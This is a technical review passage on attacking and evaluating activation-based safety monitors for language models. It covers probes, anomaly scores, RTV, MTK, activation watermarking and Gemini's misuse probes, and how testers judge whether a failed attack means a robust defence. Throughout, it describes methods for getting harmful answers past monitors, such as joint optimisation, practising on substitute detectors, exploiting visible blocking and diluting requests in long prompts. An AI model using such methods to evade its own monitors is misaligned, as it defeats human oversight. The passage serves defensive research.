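Ordinary inputs activate few features, so the combined effect of unrelated features on a probe's reading usually stays small. An attacker can look for an input that activates many features slightly. Suppose 100 features unrelated to harm each have a dot product of −0.05 with the probe's direction. Activating each at a strength of 0.2 lowers the reading by 100 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 1.

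Stevinson and colleagues tested this in small networks with fewer hidden-layer dimensions than classes. Gradient search found attacks close to those predicted from the overlaps between features, with average cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network represented the classes at right angles to each other, and none of 1,000 attack attempts succeeded.

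The pattern was weaker in image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, Stevinson and colleagues narrowed the layer before the output and measured how well the overlaps between classes predicted an attack's effects on the other classes. The correlation was 0.89 when that layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions, so overlap between the class directions cannot be their only cause. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to make a network vulnerable.

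Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and suggest that superposition may be the main cause. In their toy models, more superposition made networks more vulnerable, and training against attacks reduced superposition. Nobody has a way to vary superposition directly in a real network, so in ResNet18, a standard image classifier, they could test only the effect of training against attacks, using an indirect measure of superposition. It is therefore unknown how much of the vulnerability in real networks comes from superposition.

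In the same experiments, images from a strong attack activated 351 features on average at the last stage of ResNet18, compared with 126 for clean images. This suggests that an anomaly score could use the number of active features. But there was no detector to evade, so the attack was not optimized to keep that number low.

### Three image detectors at once

Few experiments have measured how much harder each added detector makes an attack. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) combined three detectors for CIFAR-10 classifiers and flagged an image if any of the three did. The detectors were Gong and colleagues', which takes the image as input, Metzen and colleagues', which takes the classifier's inner activations as input, and a density estimate. Carlini and Wagner had already evaded each of them separately. The activation detector is roughly comparable to a harmfulness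 probe, and the density estimate to an anomaly score.

He et al. extended Carlini and Wagner's merged function by using the highest of the three detectors' scores, and the resulting attack evaded all three. The average distortion was 0.18, about 60% more than the 0.11 needed against the unprotected classifier. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, so a distortion of 0.18 typically changes each number by about 0.003. That is less than one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale, and the change remained invisible.

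He and colleagues also built attacks against one detector at a time and tested them on the other two.

| Attack built against | Evades image detector | Evades activation detector | Evades density estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image detector | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Activation detector | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Density estimate | 21% | 18% | 100% |

An attacker who evaded the activation detector also evaded the density estimate 92% of the time without trying to. Evading the density estimate rarely helped against the activation detector. So the density estimate added little to the activation detector. But the density estimate was a weak detector, and on CIFAR-10 it had failed even against an attack that ignored it. A better anomaly score might overlap less with a trained detector.

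He and colleagues also attacked a defence with many more conditions. It classifies handwritten digits with one general classifier and 20 specialists, each trained on some of the digits, and is most confident when all the relevant classifiers agree. The attack made them agree on a randomly chosen wrong digit for every image tested. The average distortion was 2.50, about 81% more than for a single classifier.

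Researchers have also used joint optimisation to defeat activation monitors of language models, including anomaly scores.

### How much one vector can control

Experiments on language models have measured how many requirements a single vector can meet. In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) changed the vectors of the first few tokens in a text and counted how many of the following tokens these changes could control exactly. The number grew in proportion to the number of vectors changed. In a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, changing one vector of 2,048 numbers could control about 120 random tokens.

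Fort also required the same change to work in several texts at once, with a different continuation for each. Each continuation got shorter as texts were added, and their total length stayed about the same. This fits the dimension-counting argument that a vector has limited capacity and each new requirement uses up some of it. The capacity was well below the theoretical maximum, though. Each bit of output took 15 to 25 bits of control over the input in the Pythia models, and 49 in Phi-1, a Microsoft model.

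Later models can use much more of a vector. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) put one adjustable vector in front of a text without changing the model. With a single vector of 4,096 numbers, Llama-3.1-8B reproduced passages of 1,568 tokens with at least 99% of the tokens correct. It did equally well on stories published after October 2024, which it could not have memorised. For random words, which the model cannot guess from context, the limit was 792 tokens.

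The number of dimensions explains only part of this capacity. Llama-3.2-1B, the better-trained model, had a capacity of 512 tokens with vectors of 2,048 numbers, while Pythia-2.8B had a capacity of 128 tokens with vectors of 2,560 numbers.

Making a model produce 1,568 exact tokens is a far more detailed requirement than getting a harmful answer in any wording and passing two detectors. But neither Fort nor Kuratov and colleagues required their vectors to resemble normal inputs, so the vectors might lie far outside the normal range, where an anomaly score would flag them. These experiments show how much control an unconstrained vector gives over a model's output, but they don't show how much of that control would remain if the vector had to stay within an anomaly threshold.

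### From vectors to text

Most attackers can only send text, which gives much less control. A prompt of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most

20 × log₂(128,000) = 339 bits

A vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each has 65,536 bits. Choosing just the sign of each number would take 4,096 bits, so 20 tokens cannot do even that. Many activations that an attacker could set directly are therefore out of reach for a short prompt, and a solution among them may have no counterpart in text. (Models that accept images can fall in between. Fort notes that some insert an image as vectors among those of the text, which gives an attacker more direct control.)

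Fort compared control through text with control through vectors in a Pythia model with 70 million parameters. Forcing one output token took about 8 input tokens when a simple search chose the text, but only about 0.04 of one token's vector. Text needed fewer bits, with about 8 bits of input for each bit of output compared with 22 for vectors. Text gives less control mainly because each token carries few bits. A better search might also have needed fewer tokens.

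An attacker does not have to set every coordinate, however, and 339 bits still allow a vast number of prompts. As an invented example, suppose that one 20-token string in 2¹⁰⁰ produces the behaviour, and that one in 2²⁰ of those passes both detectors. That would leave 2³³⁹⁻¹²⁰ = 2²¹⁹ solutions, which is more than 10⁶⁵. Random guessing would still need about 2¹²⁰ attempts to find one, which would take about 4 × 10¹⁹ years at a billion attempts per second. Finding a solution in practice therefore requires a search guided by some measure of how close each candidate is to meeting the conditions.

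Most of these strings are gibberish and may well get high anomaly scores. Ordinary prose carries far less information per token because each token is partly predictable from those before it. The results of Kuratov and colleagues suggest roughly 3 bits per token for Llama-3.1-8B, so 20 tokens of ordinary prose carry only about 60 bits. At the same invented rates, probably no prose prompt of that length would satisfy every condition, but many 100-token prompts would, since they carry about 300 bits. If the conditions conflict so that no input can satisfy them all, the rate is zero and a longer prompt doesn't help.

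The shape of the feasible region also affects the search. In the invented example, every point on a straight line between two solutions is also a solution. Kuratov and colleagues repeatedly encoded the same 64-token text from random starting points. Each search reached a different vector, and these vectors were often hardly more alike than vectors for different texts. But unlike in the invented example, the model made errors somewhere on every straight line they checked between two such vectors. A search can therefore succeed from many starting points, but it may be unable to move from one solution to a better one nearby.

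An attack search that misses successful inputs can also make a defence look stronger than it is. He et al. attacked a defence that compares a classifier's output on an image with its output on simplified versions of the same image. On CIFAR-10, fooling the classifier on images with fewer colours took an average distortion of 0.945, while evading the full defence, which combines that check with another, took 0.601. Adding a check should not make a defence easier to evade, so the search against the single check probably missed smaller changes that would have worked.

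## Which defences leave an attacker less room?

Adding another detector of the same kind usually leaves an attacker plenty of room, because it puts only one more condition on an activation with thousands of dimensions. Several designs from 2026 are instead meant to remove something an attack depends on, such as the freedom to disguise an activation while still getting the harmful answer, or the chance to practise on a copy of the detector. The researchers who proposed these designs also ran almost all the tests of them.

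### Making an answer conflict with a disguise

A linear probe would stop an attacker completely if it read the exact direction the model needs to comply. Researchers at Worcester Polytechnic Institute designed Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV) to come close to this. They introduced it in *Revisiting JBShield* after defeating an earlier defence.

That defence, JBShield, computes one score for toxic content and another for signs of a jailbreak, and flags a prompt only if both are high. Its designers had reported that attacks aimed at it never succeeded on Llama-3-8B. The new attack lowered the toxicity score without targeting the jailbreak score. Between 41% and 53% of its prompts obtained a harmful answer without being flagged, even though the jailbreak score was above its threshold for every one of these prompts.

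RTV uses 15 measurements and a single threshold. At each of three layers, the defender subtracts the average activation of 100 harmless prompts from that of 100 harmful ones. The result is that layer's refusal direction, along which earlier work found that activations move when a model refuses. RTV takes the cosine between this direction and a new prompt's activation at each of the last five tokens, which gives 3 × 5 = 15 cosines. It then measures how far these lie from those of ordinary prompts:

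score = min(distance to harmless prompts, distance to harmful prompts)

Both are Mahalanobis distances. A plainly worded harmful request gets a low score, so RTV relies on the model to refuse it. A jailbreak should get a high score because it resembles neither group. Fifteen features also leave much less room for an attacker than 4,096 coordinates, although RTV does not measure anything outside those features.

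According to *Revisiting JBShield*, an attacker must move activations away from the refusal direction to get an answer, but towards it to look harmless, because harmless prompts have positive cosines with that direction. At a 5% false positive rate, the RTV defence flagged all 164 prompts from the attack on JBShield. Two further attacks with full knowledge of RTV succeeded on 4 and 7 out of 100 harmful requests.

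The better of these attacks used 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield. Most of that increase comes from failed searches, which run to the 600-step limit. Successful searches averaged 181 steps, less than five times as many as the attack on JBShield.

The 7% is weak evidence of robustness. The text describes an objective that rewards prompts for looking harmless, but the printed formula rewards distance from the harmless prompts. If the code follows the formula, the attack was partly pushing prompts away from looking harmless. The smallest of the five weights tried on this term worked best, which is consistent with that explanation. Tramèr and colleagues found the same kind of fault in several earlier tests, where improving the loss did not strengthen the attack.

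The claimed conflict also depends on a doubtful sign. If m₁ is the average harmful activation and m₀ the average harmless one, the refusal direction is r = m₁ − m₀, and

r·m₁ − r·m₀ = ‖r‖²

The right-hand side is always positive, so harmful prompts must on average lie further along r than harmless ones. The plots contradict this definition, with positive cosines for harmless prompts and negative ones for harmful prompts. Whichever is right, the model answers harmless prompts and refuses harmful ones, so moving an activation away from refusal should bring it closer to the harmless group. On these features, the goals of making the model comply and making the activation look harmless may be more compatible than conflicting.

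Layers may still conflict somewhat after an attack. The prompts that defeated JBShield lay between the two groups at layer 18, where the attack had changed the activations, but closer to the harmful group at layer 32. But reading several layers added little to detection in this test. Layer 18 alone caught 97.6% of these prompts, and all three layers together caught 100%.

RTV has more trouble with jailbreaks that read naturally. It caught at least 96% of the prompts from six of nine existing methods, with 50 prompts for each. The other three were harder:

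| Jailbreak method | RTV | JBShield |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, which adds a string of odd tokens | 88% | 98% |
| AutoDAN, which searches for readable prompts | 72% | 97% |
| PAIR, in which a language model rewrites the request | 58% | 77% |

JBShield had an advantage here, because it learns from 30 examples of each jailbreak method and assumes that the defender knows which one the attacker is using. RTV needs no jailbreak examples, but it missed 42% of the PAIR prompts, which weren't designed to evade it. If more than a sixth of those missed prompts also obtained harmful answers, plain PAIR's joint success rate would exceed the 7% achieved by the best attack on RTV.

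### Comparing neighbours at every layer

A single prompt determines the activations at every layer, so an attacker cannot adjust each layer separately. A detector that reads more layers therefore adds conditions without giving the attacker any new freedom. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) introduced Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), which reads every layer, in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*. They observed that jailbreaks tend to resemble harmful requests at some layers and harmless ones at others, whereas harmless prompts usually stay close to other harmless prompts throughout.

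The defender stores the last-token activations of 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts at every layer. For a new prompt, MTK sorts the 1,600 stored prompts by distance at each layer and notes the positions of the ten nearest harmless ones. The average of those positions is the new prompt's rank at that layer. If the ten nearest prompts are all harmless, the rank is (1 + 2 + … + 10)/10 = 5.5. If ten harmful prompts are nearer than any harmless one, the rank is at least 15.5. A standard anomaly detector, fitted to harmless prompts, then flags prompts whose ranks across the layers are unusual.

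Zhang and colleagues attacked MTK and four detectors that use fixed features, with full knowledge of all five. Of the four, HiddenDetect compares activations with a refusal direction, and HSF is a small classifier on the last layer. SaP checks whether an activation lies inside a safe region with flat sides, and GradSafe uses gradients instead of activations. All the thresholds were set to target a 5% false positive rate.

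| Detector | Joint success, Llama 2 | Joint success, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 78% | 90% |
| SaP | 62% | 92% |
| HSF | 48% | 90% |
| GradSafe | 50% | 81% |
| Average of these four | 60% | 88% |
| MTK | 17% | 13% |

Each of these rates is the product of two separate rates, so the true joint success rate against MTK on Llama 2 could be as high as 24%.

A fixed safe region can leave an attacker a lot of room. In the SaP results, every attacked prompt stayed inside the region, but the models still gave harmful answers to 62% and 92% of them.

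MTK's better results could mean that attackers cannot hide the changing neighbours of a jailbreak's activations, or only that ranks make it harder to search for an attack. A small change to an activation usually leaves the order of its neighbours unchanged, so the rank has a gradient of zero almost everywhere and jumps when two neighbours swap places. To use gradients, an attacker has to replace the ranks with a smooth substitute. Zhang and colleagues tried three substitutes on Llama 2, each at nine weights. Joint success averaged about 7% over the 27 combinations and never exceeded 19%.

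This sweep suggests that gradients can influence the ranks. With one replacement, MTK caught 80% of the attacked prompts at the smallest weight and 29% at the largest, while the share of harmful answers fell from 62% to 21%. The attack could make most prompts look ordinary, but it then lost most of the harmful answers. This is evidence that the two goals conflict, at least for this attack.

Other parts of the sweep are less informative about MTK. At seven of the nine weights, a second replacement obtained harmful answers at most 5% of the time, so the attack rarely worked, whether or not MTK detected it. Its best result, the 19%, came at the smallest weight, and an even smaller weight might have done better. With the third replacement, MTK's recall varied between 71% and 95% without a clear trend. All nine values match multiples of 1/21 after rounding, as they would if the test used only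 21 prompts.

A better replacement has made a weak attack work before, for example when Carlini and Wagner changed their loss for the image detector with random switching. All the attacks on MTK used the same gradient-guided search method. A search that uses only the detector's scores would test more directly whether the ranks themselves are hard to imitate. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger attack might keep activations among harmless ones at every layer and still obtain harmful answers.

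MTK also needs a fairly high false positive rate to work well. Against ordinary GCG jailbreaks, it caught 93% at a 5% false positive rate, 74% at 1% and 19% at 0.1%. It flagged only 2% of harmless prompts containing alarming words, but a quarter of its stored harmless prompts came from the same collection as those test prompts.

### Hiding the direction that the monitor reads

The tests of RTV and MTK gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector. Activation watermarking depends on keeping one part of its detector secret. Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* that little about an ordinary probe can be kept secret. Its direction reflects how the model represents harm, so an attacker with the same model can train another probe and find a similar direction.

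Activation watermarking instead creates a new direction, w, which the provider draws at random using a secret key. The provider then fine-tunes the model so that its activations point towards w during harmful replies and away from w during harmless ones. A second training term keeps the model's outputs close to those of the original model. To check a reply, the monitor computes the cosine between w and the activation at each token, then averages these cosines, giving more weight to later tokens, where harmful content is usually more explicit.

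An attacker without the key can watermark a copy of the model with a different random direction, w′, and practise attacking it. But two random directions in thousands of dimensions are almost at right angles, so an activation that avoids w′ may still point towards the defender's direction, w.

The main tests used AutoDAN to attack Qwen2.5-7B. The plain version of the attack ignored the monitor, while the other version also had to evade a substitute monitor that the attacker controlled. The table gives the share of harmful replies that each real monitor missed at a 1% false positive rate.

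| Monitor | Plain attack | Attack with a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard | 88% | 79% |
| Ordinary activation probe | 75% | 93% |
| Activation watermark | 68% | 37% |

As expected, practising on another probe helped the attacker against the ordinary probe, raising evasion from 75% to 93%. Practising on another key did not help against the watermark, where evasion averaged 37% and ranged from 24% to 59% across pairs of keys. Practising on four keys at once did not help either. Of 1,000 candidate prompts, 16 evaded all four keys, and 6 of those 16 also evaded a fifth.

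The drop from 68% to 37% is odd. Aremu and colleagues explain that evading one key does not carry over to another. That would explain why practice failed to help, but not why it made the attack much worse. The two tests selected their prompts differently, which may account for some of the gap. An attacker who knows about the watermark can still use the plain attack. If the attacker picks the better attack for each monitor, the rates are 90%, 88%, 93% and 68%. The watermark still does best, but by a smaller margin than it would at 37%.

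The guard models may be even easier to evade than the table shows. This test used a smaller version of Qwen3Guard as the substitute, but anyone can download both guard models and practise on exact copies.

These results do not apply to an attacker who can query the real detector, a case that Aremu and colleagues exclude. Such an attacker does not need a substitute and can keep the prompts that pass. When the practice key was also the real key, evasion was 100% because the test included only prompts that had already evaded that key.

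A provider can give attackers this access by accident if it visibly blocks every flagged reply, because each attempt then reveals whether the detector fired. At an evasion rate of 37%, an attacker who makes independent attempts would need 1/0.37 = 2.7 on average to find one that passes. If the provider only records alarms, the attacker can't tell which attempts were flagged, and every attempt risks raising an alarm. The chance that five harmful replies all pass is 0.37⁵ = 0.7%, or 15% at an evasion rate of 68%. A secret key is therefore most useful to a provider that reviews accounts later, but the harmful replies will already have reached the user.

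The watermark slightly reduces the model's ability. The model's scores on seven benchmarks changed by +0.1 to −2.2 percentage points, and programming dropped the most. If a key leaks, the provider has to fine-tune the model again with a new direction.

### Detectors that read different things

Two detectors constrain an attacker less if an attack that evades one tends to evade the other, as with He and colleagues' activation detector and density estimate. A probe and a text classifier are a more promising pair because their scores are less closely correlated.

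*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) provides a small test of such a pair on prompt injection, in which text in the input tells a model to abandon its developer's instructions. The researchers first looked for the layers that most influence whether the model obeys the injection. When Qwen3-4B was about to obey one, they replaced the last prompt token's activation at one layer with the average from prompts the model had resisted. This had little effect up to layer 18 of 36, but at layer 24 it made the model resist in about 90% of cases.

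They then trained probes at different layers to recognise injections. The layer-24 probe had an AUROC of 0.993 on a test that included 100 harmless questions with similar vocabulary, compared with 0.709 for a publicly available text classifier. When digits replaced some letters in the injections, the layer-24 probe caught all of them, while a probe at layer 1 caught 13%.

An attack with full access to the layer-24 probe reduced its recall from 100% to 48% at a 5% false positive rate. The text classifier's recall hardly changed, falling from 62.5% to 60%. If an alarm from either detector is enough, the pair would still catch between 60% and 100% of the attacked prompts, depending on how far their misses overlap. If the misses are independent, it would catch

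1 − 0.52 × 0.40 = 79%

This result is encouraging, but the attack did not try to evade the text classifier. An attacker who knew about the probe and the classifier would try to lower both scores. The classifier already missed more than a third of the injections before the attack. Wen and colleagues therefore describe the probe as a complement to other defences.

The model still obeyed the injections after the attack, so placing the probe where activations most influenced the decision did not force the attacker to choose between making the model obey and evading the probe. The probe measured only one of the layer's many directions.

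### Training detectors on attacks

A defender can also attack the detector, add the successful attacks to its training data and repeat. Researchers call this adversarial training. It looks for detector parameters φ that do well against the strongest attack on each training example:

minimise over φ the average of [ max over x′ of loss(φ, x′) ]

Here x′ stands for any input the attacker could use in place of the original. In practice, nobody can compute the inner maximum for a large network, so the defender has to use the best attack available.

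The invented example shows why the choice of attacks matters. The behaviour occurs only if a + b is at least 3.5, and the anomaly score flags an activation if a² + b² is above 9. Suppose also that, for harmless prompts, a and b are independent standard normal variables.

| Probe flags | Attack that passes both detectors | Harmless prompts that the probe flags |
|---|---|---|
| a > 1 | (1, 2.5) | 16% |
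| b > 2.4 | (2.5, 1) | 0.8% |
| a + b > 3.4 | none | 0.8% |

A defender who retrained the first probe only on attacks like (1, 2.5) might get the second, which catches them but misses (2.5, 1). Training on both kinds of attack could produce the third probe, which measures the same combination that the behaviour depends on and so leaves the attacker no solution. In a real network, the behaviour may depend on many directions, and harmless requests may use them too.

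Adversarial training has a mixed record on images. Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained a network against attacks, and it did better than their ordinary detectors but still missed more than half of the mislabelled images. Yun and colleagues saw a much larger improvement when they kept their detector's design but used a classifier trained to resist attacks, which made the attacker's intended behaviour harder to obtain.

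Learning from known attacks does not guarantee protection against new ones. JBShield's 30 examples of each jailbreak method helped it beat RTV on PAIR and AutoDAN, but an attack designed for JBShield still defeated it. Retraining can also reduce one type of error while increasing another. When Zhang and colleagues added harmless prompts with alarming words to SaP's training data, false alarms on such prompts fell from 3% to 1%, but recall on GCG jailbreaks fell from 73% to 41%.

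### Probes in deployed systems

Google DeepMind used the findings in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* to deploy probes that detect attempts to misuse Gemini for cyber attacks. Long prompts were one of the main problems. A simple probe averages its scores over all tokens, so an attacker can hide a harmful request in harmless text. If 100 tokens in a prompt score +5 and the other 899,900 score −1, the average is −0.9993, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. Such a probe missed 99% of the harmful requests that Google DeepMind placed among long passages of code.

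Taking the highest score instead of the average prevents this dilution, but it gives a long harmless prompt many chances to cause a false alarm. If each of 900,000 positions had an independent one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, 59% of such prompts would trigger at least one (1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^900,000). In the Gemini tests, one probe that used maximum scores flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. The probe that Google DeepMind selected for further tests uses the highest weighted average from any ten-token window. It flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts and missed 3% of long harmful ones.

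The table compares its misses with those of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that Google DeepMind asked to classify the same prompts.

| Harmful prompts | Missed by the probe | Missed by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Short requests | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Requests in long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that become harmful gradually | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Existing jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
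| Automated red-team prompts | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro created the red-team prompts by rewriting short harmful requests as parts of stories, and a second language model checked that the answers were still harmful. The rewriting did not use the probe's scores, so 42.5% is closer to what an attacker could achieve without knowing about the probe than to the result of a joint attack. The probe's training data contained no jailbreaks or red-team prompts, and adding some might reduce these misses. But *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* states that its techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

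Google DeepMind also combined the probe with a language model. The probe clears prompts with low scores, flags those with high scores and passes uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower measured error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped, and it cost about a fiftieth as much. The two detectors take different inputs, but an attacker who keeps the probe's score low enough avoids the language model entirely. The same is true of Cunningham and colleagues' system for Claude.

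## How can a tester tell a robust pair of detectors from a weak attack?

The strongest attack on RTV in *Revisiting JBShield* succeeded on 7 of 100 harmful requests. It may have failed on the other 93 because no prompt could both obtain a harmful answer and pass the detector, or because the search missed prompts that could. The measured success rate is 7% in either case, but the defence is robust only in the first.

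Nobody can try every prompt, so a failed attack cannot prove that no solution exists. But a tester can show that the attack would probably have found a solution if one existed.

### Planting a known solution

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, test attacks on image classifiers by giving them a problem with a known solution. For each image, they keep the classifier's inner layers and train a new last layer that gives one label to the image and slightly changed versions of it, and another label to a few versions at the limit of the permitted change. Those few versions are the known solutions. If an attack finds no solution here, its failure against the original classifier is poor evidence of robustness.

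Testing an attack on a detector takes two such problems. In the first, the planted solutions pass the detector, but an attack that ignores the detector could still do well if the detector rarely flags anything near the image. In the second, the detector flags the planted solutions, and the attack has to find one of them. An attack that does well on both is probably taking the detector into account.

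Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original attacks on 13 published defences, all of which stronger attacks have since broken. Eleven of the attacks failed, meaning they solved fewer than 95% of the planted problems. One solved only 4%, because of a bug that let parts of the network change during the attack. After the researchers fixed the bug and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack solved every planted problem and cut the real classifier's accuracy under attack from 60% to at most 1%.

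Two flawed evaluations passed the test, so passing does not prove that an attack is strong. In one of them, the planted problem was so easy that random changes solved it more than 75% of the time. A tester should therefore always compare the attack with random search. Four of the improved attacks failed the test and still broke the defence, so failing is not conclusive either.

In the invented two-dimensional example, the search with raw scores and weights of 1 ended at (0, 0.5) whether or not a solution existed, so its failure to find one was not evidence that none existed. For a real pair of detectors, a tester could loosen both thresholds until a known jailbreak passes, then check whether a search from a different starting point finds any solution.

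### Removing one condition at a time

A tester can also run the attack with fewer conditions. Here are invented success rates for two attacks on the same pair.

| Conditions | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer only | 90% | 15% |
| Harmful answer, passes the probe | 80% | 12% |
| Harmful answer, passes the anomaly score | 85% | 14% |
| All three | 5% | 5% |

Attack 2 rarely obtains a harmful answer even without detectors, so its 5% success rate is weak evidence that the detectors are robust. Attack 1 works well against each detector separately, so if it fails against both, either the two detectors together rule out most solutions or the search cannot balance three goals. Changing the weights, the loss or the order of steps may show which explanation is right, as it did in the honeypot re-evaluations.

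If an attack's measured success falls noticeably when the tester removes a condition, allows more changes, or loosens a threshold, the search is missing solutions. Success should not fall in these cases because every solution to the original problem also solves the easier one.

If the best result comes at the edge of the range of weights tested, as in Yun and colleagues' sweep and one of the sweeps against MTK, that is a warning sign, and the tester should extend the range. Poor results at every weight are still inconclusive, because optimizing a weighted sum of raw scores can miss some solutions whatever the weight.

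### Where the search stopped

The final scores of a failed attempt show which condition it did not meet. If nearly all failed attempts produce a harmful answer and evade the probe but not the anomaly detector, the tester should check the anomaly term in the attack objective. Its weight may be too small, or its gradient may be useless.

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turn such checks into six automatic warnings for attacks that use gradients:

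- The gradient is zero or the program cannot compute it. MTK's ranks have this problem.
- The loss changes a lot when the input barely changes, so the gradient is unreliable.
- The search found a solution and then lost it. In the four most widely used attack libraries, a standard attack returned its last input even if an earlier one had succeeded.
- The loss was still falling when the search ended. Pintor and colleagues give this warning if the last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement.
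- The attack beats a simplified copy of the defence, for example one without the detector, but not the defence itself.
- The attack fails even with no limit on changes to the image. Solutions certainly exist in that case, since the attack could replace the image with one from another class.

Pintor and colleagues recommend checking the gradients on a few inputs before running the full attack. They also caution that an attack with no warnings may still be weaker than one nobody has tried.

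The fourth check would be informative for RTV, where failed searches ran to the 600-step limit. The last check is less useful for language models, because a model might refuse a request no matter how the attacker words it.

### Counting joint successes

The joint success rate is the share of all attempts that obtain a harmful answer and pass every detector. Researchers sometimes estimate it from two separate rates. Suppose that 72% of attempts obtain a harmful answer, and that the detectors together flag 76% of attempts. Multiplying gives 0.72 × (1 − 0.76) = 0.17. But three very different sets of 100 attempts fit the same two rates:

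| | Harmful answer, passed | Harmful answer, flagged | No harmful answer, passed | No harmful answer, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 17 | 55 | 7 | 21 |
| Every prompt that passes also works | 24 | 48 | 0 | 28 |
| No prompt that passes works | 0 | 72 | 24 | 4 |

The joint success rate is 17%, 24% or 0%, depending on the row. Multiplying the compliance rate by the evasion rate (1 − recall) gives the correct figure in the first row because compliance and evasion are independent there. It also works whenever recall is calculated only over attacks that obtained a harmful answer. In the second row, that recall is 48/72 = 67%, and 0.72 × (1 − 0.67) gives 24%. Aremu and colleagues measure evasion this way, so multiplying their evasion rates by the compliance rate for the same attack gives the joint success rate.

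Whether a real monitor catches a prompt is not independent of whether the prompt works, and the dependence can go either way. Karne's linear probe did worst on the prompts that worked, missing 79% of the indirect requests that the model answered. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, tested a monitor with the opposite pattern. It takes the jailbreak wording from prompts that have already obtained a harmful answer and tries it on other harmful requests. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 81.5% of all jailbreak attempts and 95.9% of those that worked. Since it can only flag attempts that worked, about 0.815/0.959 = 85% of all attempts must have worked.

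In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) found that detection by ProtectAI-v2, a text classifier for prompt injections, was nearly independent of whether an injection worked. On a small Qwen model, the injections it missed worked 38% of the time and those it caught worked 46% of the time, with overlapping confidence intervals.

| Monitor | Attempts that worked | Attempts missed | Product | Joint success rate |
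|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karne's linear probe | 53% | 57% | 30% | 42% |
| Monitor in *JailbreaksOverTime* | 85% | 18.5% | 16% | 3.5% |
| ProtectAI-v2 | 41% | 68% | 28% | 26% |

The product is off by a factor of more than four for one of these monitors. Running the attack already gives the tester both outcomes for each attempt, so counting them together requires no further runs.

### Judges and repeated attempts

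The count also depends on what the tester accepts as a harmful answer. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, applied three judging methods to eight jailbreak methods. When they translated requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu, the attack succeeded in 96.0% of cases according to a search for refusal phrases, but in only 2.7% according to a language model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was. For one of the three target models, 31 of 50 selected responses were just the request translated back into English.

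More attempts also raise the success rate. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

At a joint success rate of 17% per attempt, ten attempts would give 84%. Real requests differ in difficulty, so the true figure would usually be lower. Nguyen and colleagues compared two jailbreak methods when one could generate up to 25 responses per request and the other only one. The first led by 32 percentage points. When both could generate up to five, it trailed by 50. (They also changed how the first method searched, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.)

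Judging errors accumulate in the same way. A judge that wrongly accepts 1% of harmless responses would accept at least one of 100 such responses 63% of the time.

When detectors are in place, an attack succeeds only if the same attempt gets a harmful answer and passes both detectors. If the first attempt gets a harmful answer but sets off the probe, and the second passes both detectors but gets a refusal, neither is a joint success. A tester who records only whether each condition was met at some point would wrongly count a joint success.

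### Thresholds set in advance

A tester who chooses thresholds after seeing the attacks can make a detector look better than it would be in use. Biswas avoided this by setting each detector's threshold on 399 harmless prompts, at a false positive rate of 1%, and keeping it for every later test. Only about four of those prompts score above the threshold, so it is a rough estimate.

The false positive rate changed a lot on new data. ProtectAI-v2 flagged 40% of harmless emails and tables, and 46% of harmless prompts containing words typical of injections. Two versions of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2 flagged 14.5% and 2.7% of the emails and tables.

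A fixed threshold can also make a useful detector look weak. Biswas asked a language model to judge whether documents contained instructions meant to hijack another model. The judge's AUROC was 0.91, but at the fixed threshold it missed 80.5% of the attacks and flagged only 0.1% of harmless documents. A lower threshold would have caught more attacks. The tester should report the result at the original threshold first, then any result at a new one, along with the harmless data used to set the new threshold.

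### Tramèr's check on detection claims

A claim of robustness can also look implausible before anyone attacks the defence. Tramèr (2022) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a robust detector could be turned into a robust classifier, though possibly an extremely slow one.

Here a detector is a classifier that can reject an input instead of labelling it. It is robust for an image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every image within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects. The theorem turns it into a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2. For a possibly altered image x̂, this classifier works as follows:

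1. Run the detector on x̂. If it gives a label, output that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and output that image's label.
3. If there is no such image, output a random label.

Suppose x̂ lies within ε/2 of x. If the detector accepts x̂, its label is correct, because x̂ is within ε of x. If it rejects x̂, the search must find something, since x itself is close enough and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different image x′, but the triangle inequality gives

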